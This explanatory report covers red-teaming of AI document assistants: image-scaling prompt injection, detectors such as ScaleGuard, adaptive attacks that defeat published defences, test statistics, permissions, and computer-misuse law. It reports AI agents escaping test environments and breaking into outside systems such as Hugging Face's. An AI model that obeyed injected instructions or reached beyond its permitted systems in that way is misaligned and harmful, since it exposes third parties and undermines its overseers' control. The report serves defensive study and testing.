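Zhao and colleagues studied pictures with hidden text that appears in a model's output only after the picture shrinks. Across four commercial models, they recovered the text in 58.75% of 300 cases when a picture 512 pixels wide shrank to 64. The rate fell to 17.68% at 128 pixels, 6.85% at 224 and 5.60% at 336. The attack is much less of a risk to a pipeline that never makes copies as small as 64 pixels, but it might be a risk to one that makes thumbnails for a quick first check.

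An agent can also read a hidden command without following it. When Zhao and colleagues put the pictures on web pages and let AI agents browse them, Gemini 3 Flash read the hidden instruction in 67.67% of cases and GPT-4o in 30.33%. Each agent took the kind of action the attacker wanted in only about 4% of cases, against a baseline of about 2%. Out of 300 cases, that is 12 against 7 for Gemini and 11 against 5 for GPT-4o, so chance could account for much of the difference.

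Averaging worked against an older attack in one set of tests but had little effect on a newer attack in another. In the 2020 tests by Quiring and colleagues, shrinking by averaging forced the attacker to ruin the cover picture. In the tests by Zhao and colleagues, averaging changed the attack's success rate from 68% to 67%. A median filter and a blur did no better, and JPEG compression followed by averaging gave 69%. The likely reason is that the two attacks hide text differently. The older one alters the few pixels that the shrinking step keeps, and averaging dilutes them. The newer one builds the letters into the broad light and dark areas of a busy picture, and averaging preserves those areas while smoothing away the detail that disguised the letters.

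Zhao and colleagues got better results with ScaleGuard, which looks for the mismatch directly. It reads the text in the full-size picture and in nine smaller copies, made at three sizes by three methods. If the same words keep appearing in the small copies but not in the full-size picture, it rejects the file. ScaleGuard cut the attack success rate on the 70 test images from 61.4% (43 successes) to 24.3% (17). The rate also fell under the stricter judge, from 15.7% to 5.7%.

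The researchers then gave the attacker access to the detector and one round of retraining, using eight pictures that had slipped past it. On 40 new images, ScaleGuard cut the adapted attack's success rate from 42.5% to 15.0%. This is encouraging, but the attacker was not strong. The adapted pictures got past the defence less often than the original ones had, although the two were tested on different sets of images, and a real attacker would have kept training or stayed with the originals.

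ScaleGuard rejected none of the 70 clean controls in the main test or the 40 in the adapted one. Because those counts are small, the 95% upper bound on the false positive rate is about 4% for the first test and 7% for the second. A rate of 4% would mean 4,000 false alarms in the month of 100,000 images. ScaleGuard also has to read every picture ten times, and Zhao and colleagues did not measure the delay.

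*Chameleon* (Zeeshan and Satti, 2025) reports an 84.5% success rate on Gemini 2.5 Flash for a scaling attack that adjusts itself after each reply, compared with 32.1% for fixed attacks. However, the paper's results tables give 87 and 91 successes in 100 trials. Zeeshan and Satti used only 20 images and tested no defence.

### Filters against harmful requests

Some pipelines also have to stop their own users from obtaining dangerous information, and images make this harder too. In *Beyond Words*, Derner and Batistič (2025) sent models the same harmful requests as typed text and as images in seven languages. With GPT-4.1-mini, switching from text to images raised the share of requests that produced a harmful answer from 2% to 21% in Slovenian, but only from 1% to 5% in English. A red team that tests only in English may therefore miss most of the problem.

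Zhang, Ge and colleagues placed Llama Guard 3 Vision as a filter in front of Qwen3-VL-8B. The success rate of direct harmful requests fell from 11.9% to 0.3%, but the rate for planned conversations, in which each message looked harmless by itself, fell only from 54.4% to 49.4%.

### Fixed attacks and adaptive attacks

The filter in that experiment looks excellent against the first kind of attack and nearly useless against the second. Nasr and colleagues found the same gap in 12 published defences for language models. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero, using either a fixed list of known attacks or automated attacks that weren't adjusted to the defence. When Nasr and colleagues adapted their attacks to the defences, they succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

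Their automated attacks work in a loop. A program proposes several hostile texts, tries them on the defended system, scores the results, and builds the next batch from the best ones. The researchers chose the type of attack that seemed most promising for each defence. They also ran a competition in which more than 500 people tried to break defences by hand.

Two of the defences closely resemble the most consistent one in the invoice-like tests. Spotlighting marks which text the model should trust, and prompt sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted material. Fixed attacks succeeded against them as little as 1% of the time, while adaptive attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time. These were text attacks on different tasks, so the figures don't apply directly to marked transcripts of images. Even so, it would be unwise to assume that a determined attacker would succeed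 only 5% or 6% of the time, as in Chen and colleagues' tests.

Training a model on recorded attacks worked no better. The attack success rate against MetaSecAlign, a model trained this way, rose from 2% to 96% under adaptive attack. Separate detectors did slightly better as a group, because one of the four limited the success rate to 71%, while the other three let through more than 90% of attacks. Many of the successful texts read like routine office notices, so a detector strict enough to catch them would also flag many real notices.

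In the automated attacks on detectors, the attacker could see each detector's confidence score, which may be an unrealistic advantage. Hiding the score probably does slow an attacker down, but human competitors with only limited information and feedback still broke every defence that Nasr and colleagues gave them. On a selected set of cases, the automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the people collectively succeeded every time.

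An adaptive test measures what a skilled and patient attacker could do, but most suppliers are not attackers. Nasr and colleagues accept that detectors are useful for stopping unsophisticated attacks, and a fixed test is a fair measure of protection against people who copy known tricks. The owner needs the adaptive result when deciding what the assistant may do without approval. The 1% from the fixed list is the wrong figure to plan with if a single successful attack could send the company's invoices to a competitor.

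### Why the percentages can't be ranked

The table shows why comparing rates across these studies can't establish that one attack is twice as dangerous as another, or one model half as safe. All the rates are for systems without an added defence.

| Study | What counted as success | Attempts per case | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | The exact tool call the attacker chose | Up to 1,600 | 47% to 100% |
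| Zhao and colleagues, reading test | The model reports hidden text only after shrinking | One finished picture | 58.75% |
| Zhao and colleagues, browsing test | The agent acts as the attacker wanted | One finished picture | About 4% |
| Zeeshan and Satti | The hidden prompt or attacker's goal takes effect | Up to 50 rounds | 87% to 91% |
| Derner and Batistič, Slovenian images | A harmful answer from GPT-4.1-mini | One | 21% |
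| Zhang, Ge and colleagues | A specific, usable harmful answer | A conversation of up to ten turns | 13.8% to 65.0% |

The 4% for browsing agents is less reassuring than it looks beside the 47% for GPT-5.5. Zhao and colleagues selected pictures that were readable after shrinking and never tuned them to make an agent act, whereas Chen and colleagues tuned each picture to produce the exact action they counted. The models, tasks and judges also differed.

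Even rates within one study may not be comparable. Zhao and colleagues warn against comparing their 58.75% with the undefended rates in their own defence tests, which used different images and another judge. Nasr and colleagues give the same warning about the 12 defences, because they tested each one the way its original paper did. Srivastava, Janardhan and Jauhari (2026), in *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies*, add that a success rate can change from one session to the next and is misleading when the attacks don't suit the application. For example, testing a banking assistant with questions about chemistry shows little about how it handles attacks related to banking.

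Results within each column of the defence table above are comparable because only the defence changes from row to row, while the model, images and definition of success stay the same. A pipeline's owner can make a similar comparison by running the same set of attacks before and after a fix.

### What a passed test can prove

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes red teaming as effective at finding vulnerabilities but notes that red teams sometimes miss them. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, works out how much an owner should change their mind after a test in which no attack succeeds.

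How much an owner can learn from a run of trials without a failure depends heavily on how rare failures are. Suppose the owner thinks it equally likely that a system fails in 1% of trials or in 0.5%. After 520 trials without a failure, the chance that the rate is 1% drops from 50% to about 7%. If the two candidate rates are 0.1% and 0.05%, the same result lowers the chance of the higher rate only from 50% to about 43%, because a system with either rate would usually pass.

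A tester needs more trials when the tolerable failure rate is lower. Kaur calculates that keeping the chance of passing a bad system below 5% takes 299 trials if "bad" means a failure rate of 1%, 2,995 if it means 0.1%, and 29,956 if it means 0.01%. A script can run 299 trials in an afternoon, but 29,956 may be impractical if a person has to prepare or check the files.

These counts again assume independent trials. A red team that needs 300 hostile invoices will probably design 30 and make ten variations of each, and variations of one design tend to fail together. The usual correction divides the number of trials by

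1 + (m − 1) × ρ,

where m is the number of variations per design and ρ measures how alike their results are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. With ten variations and a ρ of 0.1, the divisor is 1.9. The 300 files then carry about as much information as 158 independent ones, and the upper bound rises from 1% to nearly 2%. Kaur treats this as a rough guide and recommends a statistical model of the dependence for the published figure.

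Adaptive attacks need to be counted by campaign rather than by file. If an expert sends 100 files, each based on what happened to the last, that is one trial, and counting the files separately would make the evidence look far stronger than it is. A second trial requires a different person, who knows nothing of the first attempt, to start from the beginning.

An owner can still learn a lot from one campaign if the team is good at telling weak systems from sound ones. Kaur gives the example of a procedure that breaks 90% of unsafe systems and 10% of acceptable ones. If the owner thought a system was equally likely to be unsafe or acceptable, and the procedure fails to break it, the chance that it is unsafe falls from 50% to 10%. With a procedure that breaks 90% of unsafe systems and 85% of acceptable ones, the chance would fall only to 40%. Both procedures have the same attack success rate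 against unsafe systems, so the owner can't tell from that rate alone which one the team used.

To find out, the team needs a positive control, a system with a known weakness that the attack ought to break. For the invoice assistant, this could be a copy with the sanitization turned off. Chen and colleagues tried two older attack methods on six models with no added defence, and both scored 0% on every model. A blue team that used either method to test a new filter would also have measured 0%, and might have credited the filter. The newer attack broke the same unprotected models in 47% to 100% of tool-call tasks.

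Even a large and well-controlled test covers only the kinds of file in it. If all 300 invoices were PDFs, the result doesn't show how well the step handles photographs. Kaur notes more generally that a clean result is not evidence about real use unless there is some reason to think the test files resemble the real ones. That condition is harder to meet with attackers than with ordinary users, because an attacker who learns which kinds of file the test covered can choose a different kind.

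Kaur therefore wants a published result to state, among other things, what counted as one trial, the exact numbers of trials and successes, the upper bound, and how the attack performed on a positive control. A preliminary review of nine public safety documents from leading AI developers found only one result that gave the exact numbers of both failures and trials.

For the invoice assistant, an honest report of a passed test might give an upper bound of 1% on the attack success rate for PDF invoices of the kinds tested, the success rate of the same files with sanitization turned off, and the time two separate teams spent trying to get attacks past it. No number of trials can establish that a file will never cause an email to an unknown address. Limiting emails to addresses already on file comes much closer to that guarantee, provided the red team tests the limit too.

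## Who can authorise a test, and what does permission cover?

A red team testing the limit on email addresses has to try to make the invoice assistant email a stranger. The company owns the upload checks and the code that sends the email. But it rents its servers from a cloud host and its model from an AI developer, the invoices come from suppliers, and any email that gets out reaches someone else's mail server. The company's managers can authorise tests of their own code, but no single party can authorise a test of the whole pipeline.

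### Whose permission each test needs

Someone entitled to authorise the test must sign for it, even when it covers only the company's own code. The head of accounts may use the assistant every day but have no authority over the servers. Microsoft lets consultants and outside red teams test a customer's resources on Azure, its cloud service, only with explicit written authorisation from the resource owner. Microsoft does not grant that authorisation on the customer's behalf.

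Cloud hosts often give customers standing permission to run security tests on what they rent. Amazon Web Services (AWS) customers need no approval for penetration tests on resources in their own accounts, but they may not test AWS's own services. Azure customers no longer have to notify Microsoft, though they must follow its published rules. For Azure in China, Microsoft asks for advance approval and seven days' notice, because a test can look just like a real attack.

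The model provider's permission is harder to determine. Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, which also covers businesses that build products on its Claude models, permits lawful security testing of systems that the tester owns or has the owner's authorisation to test. This exception applies only to the policy's rules against breaking into computers. A separate passage on platform abuse forbids intentionally bypassing the guardrails in Anthropic's products without the company's prior authorisation, and gives prompt injection as an example.

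When a company tests its assistant with a hostile invoice, the invoice works by making Claude do something the user didn't want. The company could reasonably argue that the guardrail under test is its own, not Anthropic's. But Anthropic can suspend an account on suspicion, and the accounts department would then lose its assistant during the dispute, so asking Anthropic first is much less disruptive.

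Other providers' terms raise the same question. OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026) for individuals forbid bypassing protective measures or safety mitigations, and its agreement for business customers contains the same ban. Google's *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* allows educational or scientific exceptions, but a Google help page lists prompt injection among the signs of misuse that its systems look for. Google's systems might therefore flag a legitimate tester before Google applies an exception.

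The team can do much of its work without involving the provider. To test the file-type check, the company's own shrinking step or the text filter, the team can stop each file just before it reaches the model and inspect what the model would have received. It needs the real model only to find out whether the model obeys instructions in the file.

Testers can use made-up invoices for the attacks, but they need a sample of real ones to measure false positives. Suppliers sent those invoices to get paid, so the company should first check whether its contracts and privacy obligations allow it to use them in a security test. It can also run the sample inside its existing system, so that an outside team sees only the counts.

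| Test | Who has to agree |
|---|---|
| Made-up hostile invoices, stopped before the model | The company |
| The same invoices, sent on to a rented model | The company, and the provider if its terms require it |
| An attack on the company's rented servers | The company, within the cloud host's rules |
| An attack on the cloud host's own services | The cloud host |
| Real invoices as clean controls | The company, after checking contracts and privacy law |
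| A test email to a real supplier | The supplier |

### What the written authorisation says

An authorisation should begin by listing the systems the team may attack. For the invoice assistant, these might be a test copy of the assistant, its upload page and one mailbox that the company controls. A list of permitted systems is safer than a list of forbidden ones, because any system the drafter forgets stays off limits.

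The next clause covers methods. IBM's (2025) policy for outside researchers rules out overloading a system, entering its offices, phishing, and any test that takes data out. The company could copy most of that list, but it wants to test whether an invoice can leave by email, which the ban on taking data out would prevent. It can instead allow the team to extract only made-up invoices, and only to the test mailbox. The clause should also state whether the team may use AI agents, since an agent may try methods that nobody listed.

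The permission needs a start date, an end date and permitted hours. If the test is meant to surprise the blue team, at least one senior person outside that team has to know about it, or the company may report its own contractors to the police.

A data-handling clause specifies who may see the results, where the team stores them and when it deletes them. Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* (2025) tells researchers not to keep any data they collect and to report any they access by accident. But the blue team needs the attack files, so the authorisation can require the red team to hand those over and delete any genuine supplier data.

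Stop conditions also depend on who is testing. IBM requires researchers to stop and notify it once they have established that a vulnerability exists, or as soon as they encounter sensitive data. That rule suits an outsider who has found one flaw, but it would end a stress test at the first successful attack, before the company could measure the success rate. A hired team working with made-up invoices can keep testing after a success, but it should stop if it sees a real supplier's data, if an email goes to a real address, if the live service slows down, or if it notices activity on a system that isn't on the list.

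The contacts clause names someone on each side who can halt the test and will answer the phone during the permitted hours. It should also list the security contacts at the cloud host and the model provider, so that a tester who breaks something doesn't have to search for them.

In the reporting terms, the company sets how soon the team should report a serious flaw and when it may publish. IBM recommends waiting until at least 30 days after a fix is publicly available. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) describes a usual wait of 90 days from the report. Under IBM's recommendation, a slow repair also delays publication, which protects users of the unrepaired system but leaves them uninformed for longer.

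The last clause covers a test that reaches someone else's system. The team should stop, look no further, save its logs and call the company's contact, who then tells the other party. AWS asks customers who find a flaw in one of its services during a test to contact its security team immediately. These steps don't make the intrusion authorised, but they can limit the harm, and they show that the team didn't try to hide it.

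### Records and legal privilege

A regulator or court may later use the red team's records to judge whether the company took reasonable care. TechTarget's *What to know about red team testing and the law* reports that David Patariu, an attorney, said during a panel at RSAC 2026, a security conference, that regulators and boards will ask a company for documents showing what it did. He said scattered work tickets and people's recollections won't satisfy them. For the invoice assistant, the file should hold the signed authorisation, the hostile invoices, the software versions, the logs, and the company's decision on each finding.

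Those decisions can also hurt the company. Kip Boyle, a security consultant on the panel, warned that a finding the company chose not to fix could become a smoking gun. Suppose the team finds that photographed invoices get past the filter, and managers decide the repair costs too much. If a supplier's records leak that way a year later, the supplier's lawyers will want to see that decision.

Attorney-client privilege protects confidential communications between a client and a lawyer for legal advice, and may keep some of these records out of a lawsuit. Boyle said that copying a lawyer into emails is not enough. Patariu advised involving a lawyer before testing begins, because claiming privilege after the engineers have finished will look like an attempt to hide documents. In-house testers can't claim privilege on their own.

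Even a valid claim of privilege covers only the communication, not the fact that the filter failed. A company that withholds its test report will struggle to use it as proof of care. It could keep a factual report that it expects to show people, and get separate legal advice on what to do about the findings. Privilege rules vary between countries, so the panel's advice may not hold outside the United States.

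### Safe harbours for people the company didn't hire

An outsider who notices that the assistant follows instructions written in invoices has no contract with the company and may be afraid to report the flaw. A safe harbour is an organisation's published promise not to pursue researchers who test its systems within stated rules. HackerOne, which runs programmes that reward outsiders for reporting flaws, introduced a standard safe harbour for ordinary software in 2022 and added one for AI in January 2026 (HackerOne, 2026).

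An organisation that adopts HackerOne's *AI Research Safe Harbor Statement* agrees to exempt good-faith research from terms of service that would interfere with it, and not to sue or report the researcher. If someone else sues, the organisation will state on request that the research was in good faith.

HackerOne's AI statement differs from older policies mainly in what it counts as research. IBM protects people who access a computer solely to test for or investigate a security flaw. HackerOne's statement covers testing for "a potential flaw, vulnerability, or unintended outcome". If the assistant misreads a blurred bank account number, nobody has broken in and there may be no security flaw, so IBM's definition might exclude a researcher who studied such errors, while HackerOne's statement would cover the work.

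| | HackerOne's AI statement | IBM | GitHub |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research covered | Flaws and unintended outcomes in AI systems | Security flaws | Security research under its bug bounty rules |
| Who decides what is good faith | Not the adopter alone, in HackerOne's guidance | Not specified | GitHub alone |
| Conflicting terms of service | Waived to a limited extent | Waived | Waived for this research only |
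| Other companies' systems | Cannot authorise | Researchers may not move on to other systems | Cannot authorise |

Who judges good faith matters most when the researcher and the company are in dispute. A promise protects a researcher less if the company that made it can also decide that it doesn't apply. GitHub, Microsoft's code-sharing site, reserves that decision for itself, although it gives significant weight to whether the researcher asked first. HackerOne argues that an organisation shouldn't decide alone or withdraw protection afterwards because of a disagreement.

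Under HackerOne's AI statement, an adopter can authorise testing only of AI systems that it owns or controls. If the invoice company adopts the statement, a researcher who uploads a hostile invoice is protected against action by the company, but not necessarily by the model's provider, because the company controls the instructions and settings but has little control over the model itself. Adopting the statement doesn't widen a programme's scope, so the assistant must also be on the list of systems that outsiders may test.

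When a report affects another firm, GitHub gets that firm's written commitment not to take legal action over the report before passing on any details, and it names the researcher only with the researcher's written permission. This protects someone who came across another firm's flaw while testing GitHub, but it doesn't give anyone permission to look for one.

### Why model providers restrict outside testing

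Longpre and colleagues argue that providers' own terms deter people who could find flaws in their models. They reviewed seven companies' policies in 2024 and found that leading developers' terms prohibited much of the research that had exposed weaknesses in popular models. They knew of researchers whose accounts OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection or Midjourney had suspended during public-interest work. In the one case they describe in detail, Midjourney repeatedly suspended, without warning or explanation, an artist who was investigating whether its image generator copied existing work. The artist lost hundreds of dollars in subscriptions.

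Suspension is a serious threat because researchers need the same accounts for their other work. According to Longpre and colleagues, some choose milder attacks as a result, such as using text instead of images, or share findings only with close contacts. Much of the testing is also done on models that researchers can download and run themselves, where no provider can cut them off. This evidence comes from informal discussions among the researchers and their colleagues, and they acknowledge that it leaves out people who never started testing. It shows that the threat deters some research, but not how much.

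They propose two commitments. The first is a legal safe harbour in which the company is not the only judge of good faith. The second, which they call a technical safe harbour, protects researchers' accounts from suspension. Universities or other independent bodies could approve researchers in advance, or the company could run a transparent appeals process and restore accounts it had wrongly closed.

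Providers have reasons for keeping the restrictions. The terms give them grounds to remove attackers quickly, and an attacker's first messages may look exactly like a researcher's. Anthropic also asks researchers to coordinate the timing of publication so that attackers don't learn of a flaw before it is fixed. Longpre and colleagues reply that a safe harbour would not protect attackers, because it applies only to people who followed the rules, which an investigation can check afterwards. Checking afterwards works well for lawsuits, which are slow, but less well for account suspensions, which a provider has to decide on while the suspicious activity is still going on. Advance approval would help with that decision, but only for researchers who can get it.

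OpenAI has since extended its safe harbour to some research on model safety, after reading an early draft of the proposal. But *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research*, a Stanford HAI policy brief from February 2025, still found that no major developer offered comprehensive protection. *Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms* (Davidson, Burnat and colleagues, 2026) compared the terms of Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, OpenAI and xAI as they stood in November 2025. All five prohibited abuse of the platform, which often included breaching guardrails, and Davidson and colleagues conclude that independent work on how easily guardrails break would be prohibited. They propose a standard addendum that would permit genuine research under ethical oversight.

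Anthropic's current policy allows such testing with prior authorisation, so "prohibited" is a little too strong. Anthropic also welcomes reports of jailbreaks, which are ways to get a model past its safety rules, but the safe harbour in its disclosure policy excludes red-teaming of its models. A researcher who reports a jailbreak therefore has no promise about how Anthropic will treat the work that produced it.

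Some testing goes through the companies' own programmes instead. CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research* (2026) describes OpenAI's network of outside red-teamers. OpenAI vets and selects them, then assigns them to tests, in some cases for as little as five to ten hours a year. These testers have clear permission, but OpenAI decides what they test.

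### When an approved test reaches a stranger

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped an environment meant to be isolated and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI could authorise attacks inside its own test environment, but only Hugging Face could authorise attacks on its systems, and it had not agreed to any test.

A human tester is likely to hesitate before going beyond the list of permitted systems, but an agent may use anything it can reach to complete its task. The limits therefore have to be built into the network as well as written in the document. The test copy of the invoice assistant should be unable to deliver mail anywhere except the test mailbox, even if the model is completely fooled. Somebody should also watch the outgoing traffic during the test and be able to cut it off.

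Somebody also has to check that the isolation works before the test starts. KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude entered the systems of three organisations without permission during tests. A testing partner had misconfigured the environment, giving the model real internet access instead of a simulated connection. When a contractor builds the test environment, the authorisation should specify who checks its isolation.

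The Record reported that Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, believed OpenAI had no malicious intent. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, nevertheless sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026), the state alleges that OpenAI broke the state's Unfair Competition Law, partly through misleading statements about safety, and that its unsafe testing created a public nuisance. The state is seeking court orders, any profits from the alleged misconduct, and a penalty of $2,500 per violation from each defendant.

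Much of the case concerns how OpenAI prepared for and supervised its tests. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) quotes Bonta's office as calling the attack "entirely foreseeable", given that OpenAI knew its models were dangerous and tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight. According to the complaint, OpenAI also told the state that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK points out that these are incidents OpenAI reported, not confirmed cyberattacks. If the court accepts the state's argument, earlier escapes will count heavily against a company that keeps testing without better containment.

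In NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026), OpenAI's spokesperson said the lawsuit appeared to single the company out over a problem that every major AI lab had identified. OpenAI says it has since strengthened its safeguards and further isolated its test environments. No court has yet ruled on the claims.

In Europe, part of the dispute is whether the law covers tests at all. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported on 4 December 2026 that the European Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or possibly in January. A spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission had asked for information and was assessing the replies. The EU's AI Act exempts some research, but Bloomberg's unnamed sources said the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. Fines can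 reach 3% of a company's yearly sales.

A Commission official gave a more specific interpretation in October, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*. The official said the Commission would not apply the rules during testing, but that the Act would apply if a model got out and affected the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face. On that reading, a developer approving a test can't be sure the exemption will last until the test ends.

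## What does the law say about testing without permission and about attack tools?

A researcher who tests whether a company's invoice assistant obeys text in pictures, without asking the company, could break the law in three separate ways: by entering a computer system without permission, by getting round a technical protection, or by making or sharing an attack tool. Writing a program that generates hostile invoices may be a tool offence in some countries, even if the researcher never sends one. If the researcher instead types a hostile sentence into an ordinary invoice and uploads it, that may be an access offence, although it needs no special tool.

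### Entering a system under US law

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) is the main US federal law against breaking into computers. Its best-known offence is intentionally accessing a computer without authorisation, or exceeding authorised access, and so obtaining information from it (official text, GovInfo). The Act covers almost any computer connected to the internet. It also lets victims sue, usually if they lost at least $5,000 within a year.

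A person exceeds authorised access by using permitted access to obtain or alter information that they are not entitled to obtain or alter. The Supreme Court interpreted that definition in Van Buren v. United States (2021). Nathan Van Buren, a police officer in Georgia, had taken money to look up a licence plate in a police database that he was allowed to use only for work. The court ruled in his favour by six votes to three. According to the law firm Gibson Dunn (2021), the ruling means that the Act does not cover obtaining information for an improper purpose if the user is otherwise authorised to access it. Justice Amy Coney Barrett, quoted by SCOTUSblog, called this a "gates-up-or-down inquiry", which asks whether a person can enter a system and whether they can enter a particular part of it.

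A bad motive therefore doesn't make permitted access a crime under this part of the Act and, by the same reasoning, a good motive doesn't excuse unauthorised access. The court didn't decide whether only a technical barrier, such as a password, can make access unauthorised or whether a contract term can be enough.

Under the US Department of Justice's *Computer Fraud and Abuse Act* policy of May 2022, federal prosecutors should charge someone with exceeding authorised access only if code or configuration divides the computer into permitted and forbidden areas. Breaking a public website's terms of service is not enough. But prosecutors will treat any further access as unauthorised once the researcher has received and understood a clear written demand from the owner to stop.

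The policy also directs prosecutors to decline cases where the evidence shows good-faith security research. The researcher must access the computer solely to test for, investigate or correct a security flaw, work in a way designed to avoid harm, and use the results primarily to make such systems or their users safer. The department took this definition from a 2021 Copyright Office rulemaking. Its announcement, *Department of Justice Announces New Policy for Charging Cases*, says that someone who finds flaws in order to extort the owners would not be protected by calling the work research.

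The policy gives researchers only limited protection. It creates no legal right, so defendants can't use it to have a case dismissed if prosecutors charge them anyway. It doesn't bind state prosecutors, who have their own computer-crime laws, or companies that sue. Private plaintiffs can also argue for a broader reading of the CFAA than the department uses, including on the question about contracts that the Supreme Court left open.

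The definition may also exclude some AI research. Ilona Cohen, HackerOne's chief legal and policy officer, told CyberScoop that the policy "doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research". An invoice that extracts another supplier's records clearly exposes a security flaw, but a study of whether the assistant pays foreign suppliers later than domestic ones does not. However, a researcher could often do that study through an ordinary account, and prosecutors wouldn't charge someone merely for breaking the account's terms.

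### Is uploading a crafted image unauthorised access?

The invoice assistant's upload form accepts files from strangers. A researcher who uploads a picture with a hidden command has used the form in the ordinary way, without guessing a password or logging in as somebody else. It is debatable whether this is unauthorised access under the CFAA.

In the researcher's favour, the upload form is open, and Van Buren makes it hard to argue that an improper purpose makes using it unauthorised. The researcher also never opens the company's records; the assistant opens them with permissions the company gave it, then sends them out. The company's setup instructions may have told the assistant not to share one supplier's invoices with another. A defence lawyer could argue that such an instruction is more like an employee policy than a barrier in code, while a prosecutor could answer that it is part of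 the system's configuration.

The company would first argue that permission to submit an invoice doesn't include permission to receive everyone else's, since the CFAA's definition covers information that a person isn't entitled to obtain. Using a public form doesn't by itself show that the access was authorised. SQL injection often goes through a public form, and the database that runs the planted command also has its owner's permissions. Albert Gonzalez, whom a US court sentenced to 20 years in 2010 for stealing millions of payment card numbers, had worked with others who used SQL injection to get into company networks.

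The weakness of a barrier is little defence for a researcher who gets past it. The Justice Department notes in its policy that technology often "permits" illegal access despite defenders' efforts, and that even a barrier that fails can show that the owner wanted to keep people out. Prosecutors must still prove that the researcher knew the facts that made the access unauthorised. A researcher who carefully hid a command from human readers will find it difficult to claim they thought the company would approve.

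The company's argument is much stronger if the assistant returns other suppliers' records than if it only adds a harmless word to its reply. In the second case, the researcher has changed the assistant's behaviour but obtained nothing from a forbidden area. This is one reason for researchers to use the mildest command that demonstrates the flaw.

Another CFAA offence covers anyone who knowingly transmits "a program, information, code, or command" and thereby intentionally causes damage without authorisation, even if they did not need unauthorised access to do it. Damage includes harm to the integrity or availability of data. If someone sends a hostile invoice intending to make the assistant delete last year's accounts, and it does, it is no defence to this charge that anyone may upload an invoice.

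### The UK's broader access offence

The researcher's argument is harder to make under the UK's *Computer Misuse Act 1990*. Under section 1, a person commits an offence by causing a computer to perform any function with intent to secure access to a program or data, knowing that the access is unauthorised. Section 17 defines access to include having data output from the computer. Consent must come from someone entitled to control that kind of access.

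Sending a hostile invoice fits these words quite well. The researcher who sends it causes the company's computer to process a picture, hoping to receive records that the company never agreed to release. The offence doesn't require the attempt to succeed, so the researcher could be guilty even if the assistant ignores the command.

In Director of Public Prosecutions v Lennon (2006), the English High Court held that a mail server owner's implied consent to receive email doesn't cover messages sent to disrupt the system. A teenager had sent his former employer about five million emails, and the first judge had dismissed the case because a mail server exists to receive email. The charge was interference with a computer, not access, but a prosecutor could similarly argue that a company that invites people to upload invoices hasn't consented to files designed to take over its AI assistant.

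The Computer Misuse Act has no defence for someone who meant well. Computer Weekly's *Computer Misuse Act reform to move forward in National Security Bill* describes how police came to the door of Simon Whittaker, a security consultant in Belfast, after wrongly connecting his research with WannaCry, a ransomware attack that spread worldwide in 2017. In a 2020 survey by the CyberUp Campaign, which lobbies to change the law, 80% of security professionals worried that they could be prosecuted for doing their jobs. The campaign has an interest in a high figure, and worry is not evidence of prosecutions, but that worry may still affect which flaws people are willing to investigate.

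### The UK reform announced in May 2026

Earlier attempts to add a defence failed. One amendment, which the CyberUp Campaign has circulated, would have protected defendants who proved that their actions were necessary to detect or prevent crime, or "justified as being in the public interest". In January 2025 the science minister, Patrick Vallance, rejected other amendments, saying criminals could exploit them as a loophole. In December 2025 the security minister, Dan Jarvis, committed to changing the Act to protect security professionals.

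The government announced on 13 May 2026 that a National Security Bill would update the Act. Briefing notes quoted in the CyberUp Campaign's *Campaign welcomes King’s Speech commitment to update the Computer Misuse Act* say the bill is meant to "unlock the power of cyber security professionals" and make it easier for them to protect computers. That could mean a defence in court, but the wording isn't specific enough to guarantee one. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) says the same plans would give law enforcement updated powers, including a Cyber Crime Risk Order, which could restrict what a suspected cybercriminal does. The Record's *UK moves to shield security researchers in cybercrime law overhaul* noted that the government had published no draft and that it was unclear whether ministers intended a formal defence.

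The National Security Bill was still forthcoming in July, when several members of the House of Lords raised the issue while debating the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. CyberUp Campaign's *Campaign mentioned as several peers call for CMA reform in CSR Bill* reports that the government confirmed it still expected to make the change through the National Security Bill. The official online version of the Act, current to 10 September 2026, lists no research defence among the changes yet to come into force.

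The campaign has proposed a more detailed test than the old public-interest amendment. Computer Weekly's *CYBERUK ’26* (2026) describes the campaign's framework, under which a court would weigh the work's benefits against its potential harms, ask whether the researcher took all reasonable steps to reduce the risk, and consider the researcher's intentions and competence. In a test using a hostile invoice, a court might ask why the researcher extracted a real supplier's bank details when a harmless marker would have proved the same flaw.

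Even a good defence of this kind wouldn't necessarily spare a researcher a police visit, the seizure of a laptop or legal bills, because a defendant normally raises it after prosecutors have brought a charge.

### Portugal's conditions

Portugal's Decreto-Lei 125/2025 already exempts good-faith security research from punishment if it meets certain conditions, even when the system's owner hasn't given permission. According to Computer Weekly, the researcher may act only to find vulnerabilities, must report them immediately, and must avoid harmful methods such as installing malware or overloading a service. The researcher must also preserve the integrity of any data and delete it within ten days after the flaw is fixed.

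The decree's conditions bar a researcher from seeking financial gain beyond normal professional pay, which rules out demanding money for a report. They also forbid phishing and other social engineering, and it isn't obvious whether that ban covers a command that deceives an AI assistant but no person. A careful researcher could reduce the uncertainty by using two supplier accounts of their own and checking whether an invoice from one makes the assistant reveal records from the other, which would keep anyone else's data from leaving the company.

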